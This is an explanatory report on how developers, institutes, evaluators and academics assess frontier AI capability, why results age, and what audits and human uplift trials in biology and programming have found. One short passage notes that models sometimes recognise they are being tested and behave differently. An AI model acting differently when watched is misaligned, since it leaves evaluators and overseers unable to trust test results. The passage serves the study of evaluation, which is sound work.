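# How organisations track frontier AI capability, and how quickly their assessments go out of date

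## Who tracks AI capability, and how an assessment goes out of date

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers, government institutes, non-profit evaluators, academics and companies that buy AI all produce capability assessments, which are dated statements of what a model or class of models can do, based on tests, expert judgement or both. The work resembles product testing, except that the product changes every few weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released from 9 to 18 November 2026.

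### The organisations and their access

Developers have the fullest access. They can test a model while still training it and watch their own staff work with it. They need the results to sell the model and to apply their own safety rules, which tie precautions to capability thresholds. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and is the first model it has released to outsiders that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

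Some measurements can be made only inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and at 46% in October. Success rates varied widely by task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* discloses another internal measure, how accurately the company's models predict the next fragment of text in a dataset kept out of training. Outsiders cannot check either set of figures without the company's data.

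Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, need to find out whether a model creates a security risk while there is still time to act. Their access to unreleased models depends largely on the developers' consent, and they can lose that access. thezvi's *AI #190* listed the UK institute regaining access among the news of October 2026.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation want comparisons that hold across developers and over time. They do much of their testing with the same access as any paying customer, but some of it starts before a model's release. For example, Epoch AI's published data include runs of pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

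Academics usually want findings that will outlast the model they tested. They mostly work with public products and can't access some frontier models. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS).

A company that buys AI has a narrower question than other testers, which is whether a model can do the company's work at a tolerable price. Unlike them, it has its own real tasks to use as tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general capability ranking, so a buyer cannot rely on such a ranking to tell whether a model can do its work.

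Developers decide who may examine their unreleased AI systems, and when. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, goes further in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, saying that the only checks on the development of AI systems are internal to the firms. Taken literally, that is too strong, since outsiders do test models, some of them before release. OpenAI has also agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", outside testers who work within the company, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

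### The parts of a test

A test of a model has four parts, and a change in any of them can change the score.

The tasks are problems such as mathematical questions, software to repair, or a simulated network to break into. A benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks with a scoring rule.

The harness is the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. On its own, a model can only produce text, but with a harness it can run code, read the error message and try again.

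Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, reasoning settings, tools and computing budget. Epoch's data, for example, list Claude Opus 4.6 in at least five settings, from no reasoning to the maximum. A tester who uses only the lowest setting gets a lower bound on the model's ability.

Scoring turns what the model did into a number. A program can check a numerical answer, while human graders rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build for one test in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a release-day review by a benchmarking company. A model can do very well on both kinds of scoring and still fail Hong's test, which compares it with an employee.

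Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would in use, a problem that no choice of tasks fully removes. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's account of its safety documentation.

### From the end of training to a decision

Six dates matter in the life of an assessment:

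1. The developer finishes training the model.
2. The developer's own staff start to use it.
3. The developer releases it to the public.
4. Someone runs the test.
5. The tester publishes the result.
6. A reader takes a decision on the strength of it.

Developers, or outsiders with access, can test a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The evaluation lag is the time from public release to the publication of a result, and it can be zero. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis published independent scores the same day. But the evaluation lag leaves out the time before release, when OpenAI's staff were already using the model. During that time it was an internal model, one that its developer has trained and may be using but has not released.

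Only the developer can shorten the time between the end of training and the first test, because nobody else has the model. It can also shorten the wait for outside evaluators by giving them early access. A government institute with early access can have its findings ready by release day. It is also close to policymakers, so it can shorten the time from result to decision. A non-profit that relies on public access cannot begin testing before the release, but it can save time by preparing its tasks and harness beforehand and publishing without peer review.

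Academics can save the most time between running a test and publishing the result, because writing and peer review are slow. Posting a preprint, a paper released before review, avoids much of the wait. A company that tests for its own purposes can skip publication and make its decision the afternoon it gets the result, but then nobody else learns from it.

### Four ways to go stale

An old result remains true of the system tested, but readers can apply it to a narrower range of other systems as time passes. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how far a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and settings have changed. Claim currency can fail in four ways.

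**A better model appears.** The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. The median leader in that period led for about seven weeks, and the longest, OpenAI's o1, led for 98 days.

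Epoch AI counts any increase in the highest estimated score, however slight, as a change of leader, and it refits old scores as new data arrive. Some of the 17 changes therefore fall within the margin of error. Under the same rule, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, never counts as a leader because it scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, even though the error ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely.

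The lead has changed at least twice since that count ended. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra reached 169 and that Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 174 on 9 November 2026. Epoch has also revised its method so that it can state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

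**The same model gets better tools or settings.** An old score can mislead even when no new model has come out. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzles whose rules the model has to work out by acting in them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The gap doesn't measure progress over time, but it shows how much a conclusion like "this model cannot do X" may depend on the setup. Anyone who builds a better harness a month after the test can overturn that conclusion without changing the model.

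An assessment can go out of date when its test saturates, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber-attack skill. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Testers can respond to saturation by adding harder tasks, as Artificial Analysis is doing for a robotics test on which the three leading models scored 79, 78 and 75. However, scores on the new version can't be compared directly with those on the old.

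OpenAI proposes text prediction as a common measure of AI capability, partly because it has stayed in use, whereas the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated around GPT-4. Scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models (lower is better). However, nobody can tell from the score alone which abilities a model has. OpenAI concedes that nobody could have known in advance that strong cyber and mathematical skills would appear at the levels where they did.

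**The model behind a product name changes.** "ChatGPT" names a service, and its owner can replace the underlying model without changing the name. Some services also route requests to different models depending on their content. Iacono cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead if they set off Fable 5's safeguards. Opus 4.8 scores nearly three points lower on Epoch's index. A tester asking about dangerous chemistry might then measure the weaker model and publish the result under the stronger one's name. The usual protection is to record a dated identifier for the exact version. Of 40 studies Iacono examined, seven gave one or something comparably precise.

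### The arithmetic of delay

For some quantities it is possible to say how much an old result understates the present. Suppose a quantity doubles every *d* months. Its value at time *t* is then its starting value times 2^(t/d). Divide the value today by the value *L* months ago, and the starting value cancels, leaving

2^(L/d).

A result *L* months old falls short by that factor. Nine months is a realistic value for *L*. In Iacono's 40 hand-picked studies, which may not represent the field, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. Published estimates of *d* include four months and seven months for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

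| Age of the result | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |

So if the best model could manage one-hour tasks nine months ago, the best model today would manage tasks of nearly five hours on the faster trend and about two and a half on the slower. When there are several delays, their growth factors multiply, so on the faster trend three months between release and testing and six more before publication give 1.7 times 2.8, or about 4.8. Saving a month at any stage reduces this total by the same factor, so a tester may as well save it where that is easiest.

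The calculation assumes that the tested model was at the frontier when it was new. If it was already behind, the shortfall is larger. The result also depends heavily on *d*, which people dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends overstate progress on real work, and that the task length at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular extrapolations imply. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but if Naam is right, the factors in the table are too high for real work.

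More fundamentally, the formula holds only for a quantity that grows exponentially, and much of what testers report does not. A success rate, for example, cannot pass 100%. OpenAI's figure for research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% in seven months, so it could double only once more, to 92%. The formula fails completely on a saturated test, because the score stays the same while models keep improving. An ECI score falls behind by a number of points rather than by a multiple. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so someone still testing GPT-5 in April faced a frontier gap (the difference in score from the best publicly available model) of 11 points.

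Findings about people do not follow such a curve. Whether patients trust a chatbot's advice, or how a hospital fits one into its routine, depends on habits and institutions, which change more slowly than the models do. Iacono expects such findings to age more slowly than rankings, but cautions that the model is still part of what the researchers tested. Studies of uplift, which measure how much more people achieve with a model than without it, are a mixed case because the help the model gives may change within a year even if the participants are much the same.

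## Academic studies: which models they test and how far behind those are

Since 2022, academics have published more than 18,000 papers that test language models on practical work such as diagnosing patients, teaching and writing code. In most of them, the best model tested was already weaker than the best one available to the public. The largest audit of these papers measures this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than by release date alone, because a company may release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. The audit's findings therefore depend on how the index works.

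### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can rank every model. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, and testers rarely run the same benchmarks on every model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark is

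score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

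The estimates come from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 unknowns, with one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They used a computer to search for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. This works only if the results overlap. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, then B links A to C without a direct comparison. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would have too few links.

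Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's public index rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

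These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. With a different zero, the same two models could have scored 30 and 50. The difference between their scores is meaningful, because on any given benchmark, a fixed difference in capability multiplies the odds of success (the benchmark score divided by what is left of 100%) by the same factor anywhere on the scale.

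The same difference in capability can look small on one benchmark and large on another. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, has a capability of 1.66, which is 0.99 below GPT-5. On WinoGrande, the formula predicts 84% for GPT-4o mini and 93% for GPT-5, which might look like a modest improvement. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, it predicts 2% for GPT-4o mini and 50% for GPT-5.

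One number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Their benchmarks also favour mathematics and reasoning, so a model trained for medicine could score low on the index and still be good at medicine.

### The Frontier Lag audit

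In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for work on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They first posted the audit in May 2026 and revised its figures in September, so older quotations may not match the numbers that follow.

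For each paper, the study subtracted the index score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available when the tests ran. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which this was possible. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and one major generation of a model line is worth about 12. The frontier rose by roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap amounts to about ten months of progress.

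The gap varied widely between papers. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model itself, while a quarter were more than 16 points behind it. The median gap was 3.09 points for papers on scientific reasoning and 12.63 points for papers on education.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points for each year of publication. Researchers move to newer models, but about two-thirds as fast as the frontier moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most common main model in 2023, followed by GPT-4 until autumn 2025 and then GPT-4o until early 2026, when it was well over a year old.

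Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions about AI than in papers with positive ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They had expected the lag to come more from sceptics who test an old model and conclude that AI doesn't work.

### Older models, weaker versions and missing settings

A study can fall short of the frontier because it tests an old model, because it tests a weaker version of what the company sold at the time, or because readers can't tell how the researchers set the model up. Gringras and Salahshoor track these problems separately and choose not to combine them into one score.

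They call the first of these temporal lag, and it accounts for much of the ten-point gap. Tier lag is the loss from choosing a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same company, such as GPT-4o, was available. They count it only where the company released the two models within 90 days of each other. Among the 4,014 papers with a stronger model to compare, the median shortfall was 12.63 points, but that figure is fragile. In 2,588 of those papers the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which qualifies only because the recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days. With that date the median drops to 8.54 points, and on the rival index from Artificial Analysis it is zero. The rule also includes only papers where a better model exists, so the shortfall on Epoch's index could not have been negative.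 It is safer to say that some researchers tested lesser versions than to put a number on the loss.

The evidence on missing settings is much firmer, because it requires only reading what the papers report. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether it was on. In abstracts the figure was 2.2%. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Prompting was reported more often, at 71.9%. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests, which readers need to work out what else the researchers could have tested.

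Gringras and Salahshoor use an invented but realistic paper from 2026 to show how these shortfalls add up. Its researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis with a bare prompt, no reasoning, no tools and no web search, and they don't report the exact version of the model. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis.

The scores from Ho and colleagues give a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose the tests ran in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. GPT-4o scores 1.77, which is 0.11 above GPT-4o mini and 0.88 below GPT-5. The mini model was therefore 0.99 behind GPT-5, nearly as far behind as the original GPT-4, which trails by 1.05. Almost all of the mini model's gap comes from its age, although a reader would be more likely to notice the word "mini".

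The missing reasoning and tools add to that gap, but the index can't measure by how much. For each model and benchmark, Epoch uses the best result anyone has obtained across different settings, so the scores for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both assume a competent tester. Gringras and Salahshoor try to show the effect of poor settings on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades to the model and its setup, ending at 9.9%. But they interpolated six of the nine steps from other results, and the three they measured directly also involve switching to an older model. The exercise shows that small losses multiply, but it can't be used to estimate how much the imaginary diagnosis study lost.

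Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that tested models at least 12 points behind the frontier, had a gap in their testing or reporting of settings, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires only a general conclusion or a missing human comparison, rather than both.

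An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Not all of these generalisations are mistakes. A researcher who has tested ten leading models from five companies has some grounds to generalise about language models, but Gringras and Salahshoor code that abstract the same way as one based on GPT-4o mini alone.

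### How far the ten-point gap can be trusted

The audit found that most papers don't say when their tests ran, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess most of the dates, which is the audit's biggest weakness. They assumed that each test ran 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later, and used the real date wherever a paper gave one. The measured gap is very sensitive to this assumption, because an earlier test date means the model is compared with a weaker frontier, which makes the gap smaller.

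| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points | Same gap as months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 4 |
| Only papers that state the date (746) | 3.52 | 3 |

Only the bottom row avoids guessing test dates, because it covers the 746 papers that state them. Its figure is a third of the headline figure. Those papers aren't typical, though. Medical researchers state test dates far more often than researchers who test coding (28% against 5%), and people who report dates may be more careful in general, including about which model they choose.

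There is another reason to think that 10.45 points overstates how old the models were when researchers tested them. The 180 days approximate the usual time from submission to publication, but researchers also need time before submission to analyse their results and write them up. The real delay for journal articles is therefore probably longer than 180 days, which would reduce the gap. Preprints can appear within weeks of the tests, which would increase it.

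The top row may matter more to readers. It treats the publication date as the test date for nearly all papers, so it approximates how far a paper's best model is behind the frontier when the paper appears. A hospital manager reading a new article cares little about whether the researchers chose a good model a year earlier. By this measure, the median paper is about 15 points behind at publication, and it falls further behind while people keep citing it.

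The finding that the gap is growing is more robust than the estimate of its size. The gap grows by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumed delay. It also grows when Gringras and Salahshoor replace Epoch's index with the one from Artificial Analysis or with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Epoch's scores and the Arena ratings correlate closely (0.93 across 53 models).

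Using a language model to read the papers adds further error. Gringras and Salahshoor used DeepSeek V4 Flash and checked its answers against their own coding of a sample. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an abstract generalises about AI, but only 0.56 on which model a paper was mainly about. The two humans agreed with each other on the second question at 0.68. They had planned in advance to stop and fix the procedure if this figure was below 0.80, but they continued. They later applied a mechanical rule that takes the highest-scoring model in each paper, which gives the smallest gap for that paper. Taking the model furthest behind instead gives a median gap of 14.01 points.

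Gringras and Salahshoor make a less generous choice with papers that say only "ChatGPT", treating them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo even in 2025 and 2026, when the service ran on much better models. They count 810 papers from 2025 whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those name the model. When they instead assign the model according to the date, the overall median gap falls to 9.01 points. The largest lags in the audit may therefore be partly due to vague naming.

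The search also missed many papers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it found about 60% of the relevant work in two large subject categories. But a sample of the missed papers was, if anything, slightly further behind, so the omissions probably don't explain the gap.

None of this shows whether the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor, who reran none of the studies, write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". GPT-5 might also have failed at the imaginary diagnosis task. Still, there is reason to think that newer models would sometimes change the conclusions. Iacono cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, and GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of professional health questions. But OpenAI was reporting on its own products, and the prompts and tools changed along with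 the models.

### The age of models in journals, preprints and trials

Iacono's audit of 40 studies measures how many days old each model was when the research appeared. This method doesn't require guessing when the tests ran or depend on a capability index, but it doesn't distinguish between strong and weak models of the same age.

The newest model tested was a median of 281 days old overall, 395 days old in the 25 journal articles and 56 days old in the 14 preprints. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, however, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 cases, a successor to at least one of the tested models was already out. Only three teams had clearly rerun part of their work on a successor, and a fourth had added a late check with a newer model.

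Iacono found this small, hand-picked sample with help from an AI system and coded it alone, but published the coding for every item, so anyone can check it.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For the 5,775 records that allowed it, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

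Some of that rise was bound to happen. In early 2023 there were hardly any old chatbots to test, and a model line that gets no more releases ages by one quarter every quarter whatever researchers do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore worked out how fast the lag would have grown if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. The answer is 0.753 quarters per quarter. The actual growth was 0.329, and the share of ageing that researchers avoided by switching to newer models is

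1 − 0.329/0.753 = 56%.

This fits Gringras and Salahshoor's finding, reached by a different method, that researchers keep switching to newer models but not fast enough to stop the gap from widening.

Randomised trials, the most trusted kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial named a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag to researchers' choice of models, which they say could be better, rather than to the time that trials with human participants take. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

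That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The comparison rests on only 22 trials, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge. A deeper problem is how they date the models. When a paper names a family such as GPT-4, they use the date of the family's most recent release before publication, not the date of the version the researchers tested. This hides delays when a family is still in development, because a team that tested the original GPT-4 and spent two years on its trial would look as up to date as one that tested the latest GPT-4 release last month.

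The same goes for the discontinued families. A team that began a trial in 2023 with the ChatGPT of the day chose a current model, and the family became obsolete while they worked. This counts in the data as choosing an old model. Separating choice from delay would require the date on which each team chose its model, which trial registrations might provide.

### Which conclusions age quickly and which slowly

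The age of a model matters more for some conclusions than for others. Iacono proposes sorting conclusions by how much they depend on the current state of the technology, but nobody has yet tested the proposal.

Rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do go out of date fastest. Claims about a product, such as which requests it refuses, how fast it answers or what it costs, also go out of date quickly, because a company can change these without releasing a new model.

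It is harder to tell whether findings about kinds of error still apply to newer models. A new model may make half as many mistakes as the old one but still make the same kinds, for example by being too confident when it is wrong. Retesting some typical failures would show whether the pattern remains, which the overall score would not show.

Findings about people and institutions usually last longer, unless they depend on the quality of the model. For example, a study in which students learned less with a chatbot may only show that the chatbot gave poor explanations.

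Among claims about AI's abilities, negative ones are the most likely to go out of date, because models mostly improve. If a model passed an exam in 2024, it remains true that AI can pass that exam, but a failure supports a claim about AI only until another model passes. Papers with negative conclusions don't test older models than other papers do, according to the Frontier Lag audit, but the lag is more likely to leave their conclusions outdated.

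The imaginary diagnosis study's narrow claim, that GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt missed most of these diagnoses in September 2025, will still be true in ten years. Its broad claim, that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, was doubtful on the day it appeared, because the researchers hadn't tried anything close to the best model. If they had also recorded how doctors reacted to the wrong answers, that might turn out to be the most lasting part of the paper.

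### What researchers and journals could do about it

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its 13 items cover the exact model and the dates of testing, the model's place in the company's range, the reasoning, tool and prompt settings, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model version, a statement of whether the paper is about the frontier or a more ordinary level of AI, and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They estimate reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

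The test date isn't among those three. That seems a mistake, because without test dates the median gap in their own audit ranges from under 4 points to nearly 15, depending on the date assumed. A separate specification for the same checklist requires the date and version but not the other two items. Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. Requiring all four items would resolve the difference and take about one more line.

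It is unclear whether journals would enforce any of this. Under CONSORT-AI, a medical reporting standard, researchers running trials are already supposed to state the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, against 83% of studies that compared models with each other. Some trials may give it later in the paper, where readers who stop at the abstract won't see it. Researchers will probably follow a checklist just as inconsistently if nobody checks it at submission.

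Even if everyone complied, a checklist would make the lag visible but wouldn't reduce it. To reduce it, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to the best models. This would help if researchers test old models because they can't afford new ones, but not if the delay comes from writing and review. The audit doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

The easiest remedy is to include the test date in the claim. Iacono recommends reporting that a specific version, run on a specific date with specific settings, achieved a specific result, rather than writing "LLMs achieve 68%". When a journal accepts a paper, the researchers could also add a short note listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. This requires no new experiments, but the note needs to be in the abstract to do much good, since that is the part journalists and policy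 staff are likely to read.

Readers can learn from a note that a conclusion may have changed, but finding out whether it has requires a new test. Rerunning every study after every model release would be impractical, so Iacono suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance and running only those on a newer model. The set should contain the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline ones and dangerous mistakes. The original results stay as they are, and the new ones go into a dated supplement.

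Rerunning part of a test is a good idea, but a small sample limits its precision. If a model gets 68% on 50 randomly chosen cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. A rerun of that size would easily catch a jump like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, but could miss an improvement of five points. If evaluators deliberately choose the hardest cases instead, the score no longer estimates the score on the whole test. A partial rerun is therefore much better suited to checking whether "AI can't do this" still holds than to updating a figure. Iacono leaves open whether small reruns predict the results of full ones.

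For long trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest fixing in advance how doctors use the system, but replacing the model when a newer one comes out. The trial would then show whether giving doctors an up-to-date assistant helps patients, which is close to what a hospital wants to know. It would be harder to tell which model helped, and if an early version did harm and a later one did good, the average could hide both effects. Researchers could look for such a change by recording which version each patient's doctor used, provided the trial was large enough to split by version.

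## Trials with people: laboratory biology and software development

To measure uplift, researchers have to watch people work with and without a model, which takes far longer than running a benchmark. In 2025, one team ran such a trial with beginners in a biology laboratory, and METR ran another with experienced programmers. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the biology trial with 2026 models. METR tried to repeat its programming trial, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

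### Why a trial takes months

According to a METR (2026) post by one of the biology trial's organisers, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But o3 answered those questions alone, whereas a beginner using a model has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* likewise argues that existing tests may miss important physical obstacles. A trial measures what the person and the model achieve together, so its results also reflect poor questions, missed errors and mistakes in the procedure.

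Researchers first have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. They then assign participants to groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't. After the participants have done the tasks, the researchers mark the work and analyse the results.

The biology trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost even more, at $2.9 million. The advantage of a benchmark is that testers can rerun it on each new model. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and four frontier models came out during the trial.

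### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with internet access but no AI, and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested what they could do without the restrictions on the public versions.

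The tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

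The ratios in this table come from Hong and colleagues. Most of the percentages follow from those ratios and the differences that they report.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
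| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the team had specified in advance. It comes from five successes in the internet group and four in the model group, so one more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

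Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the result as a good guess rather than a confirmed finding.

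Other results suggest that the models helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the team made many comparisons and did not correct for their number.

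The transcripts suggest some reasons why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. About 40% of them never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavy users of the models were not clearly better at cell culture than light users.

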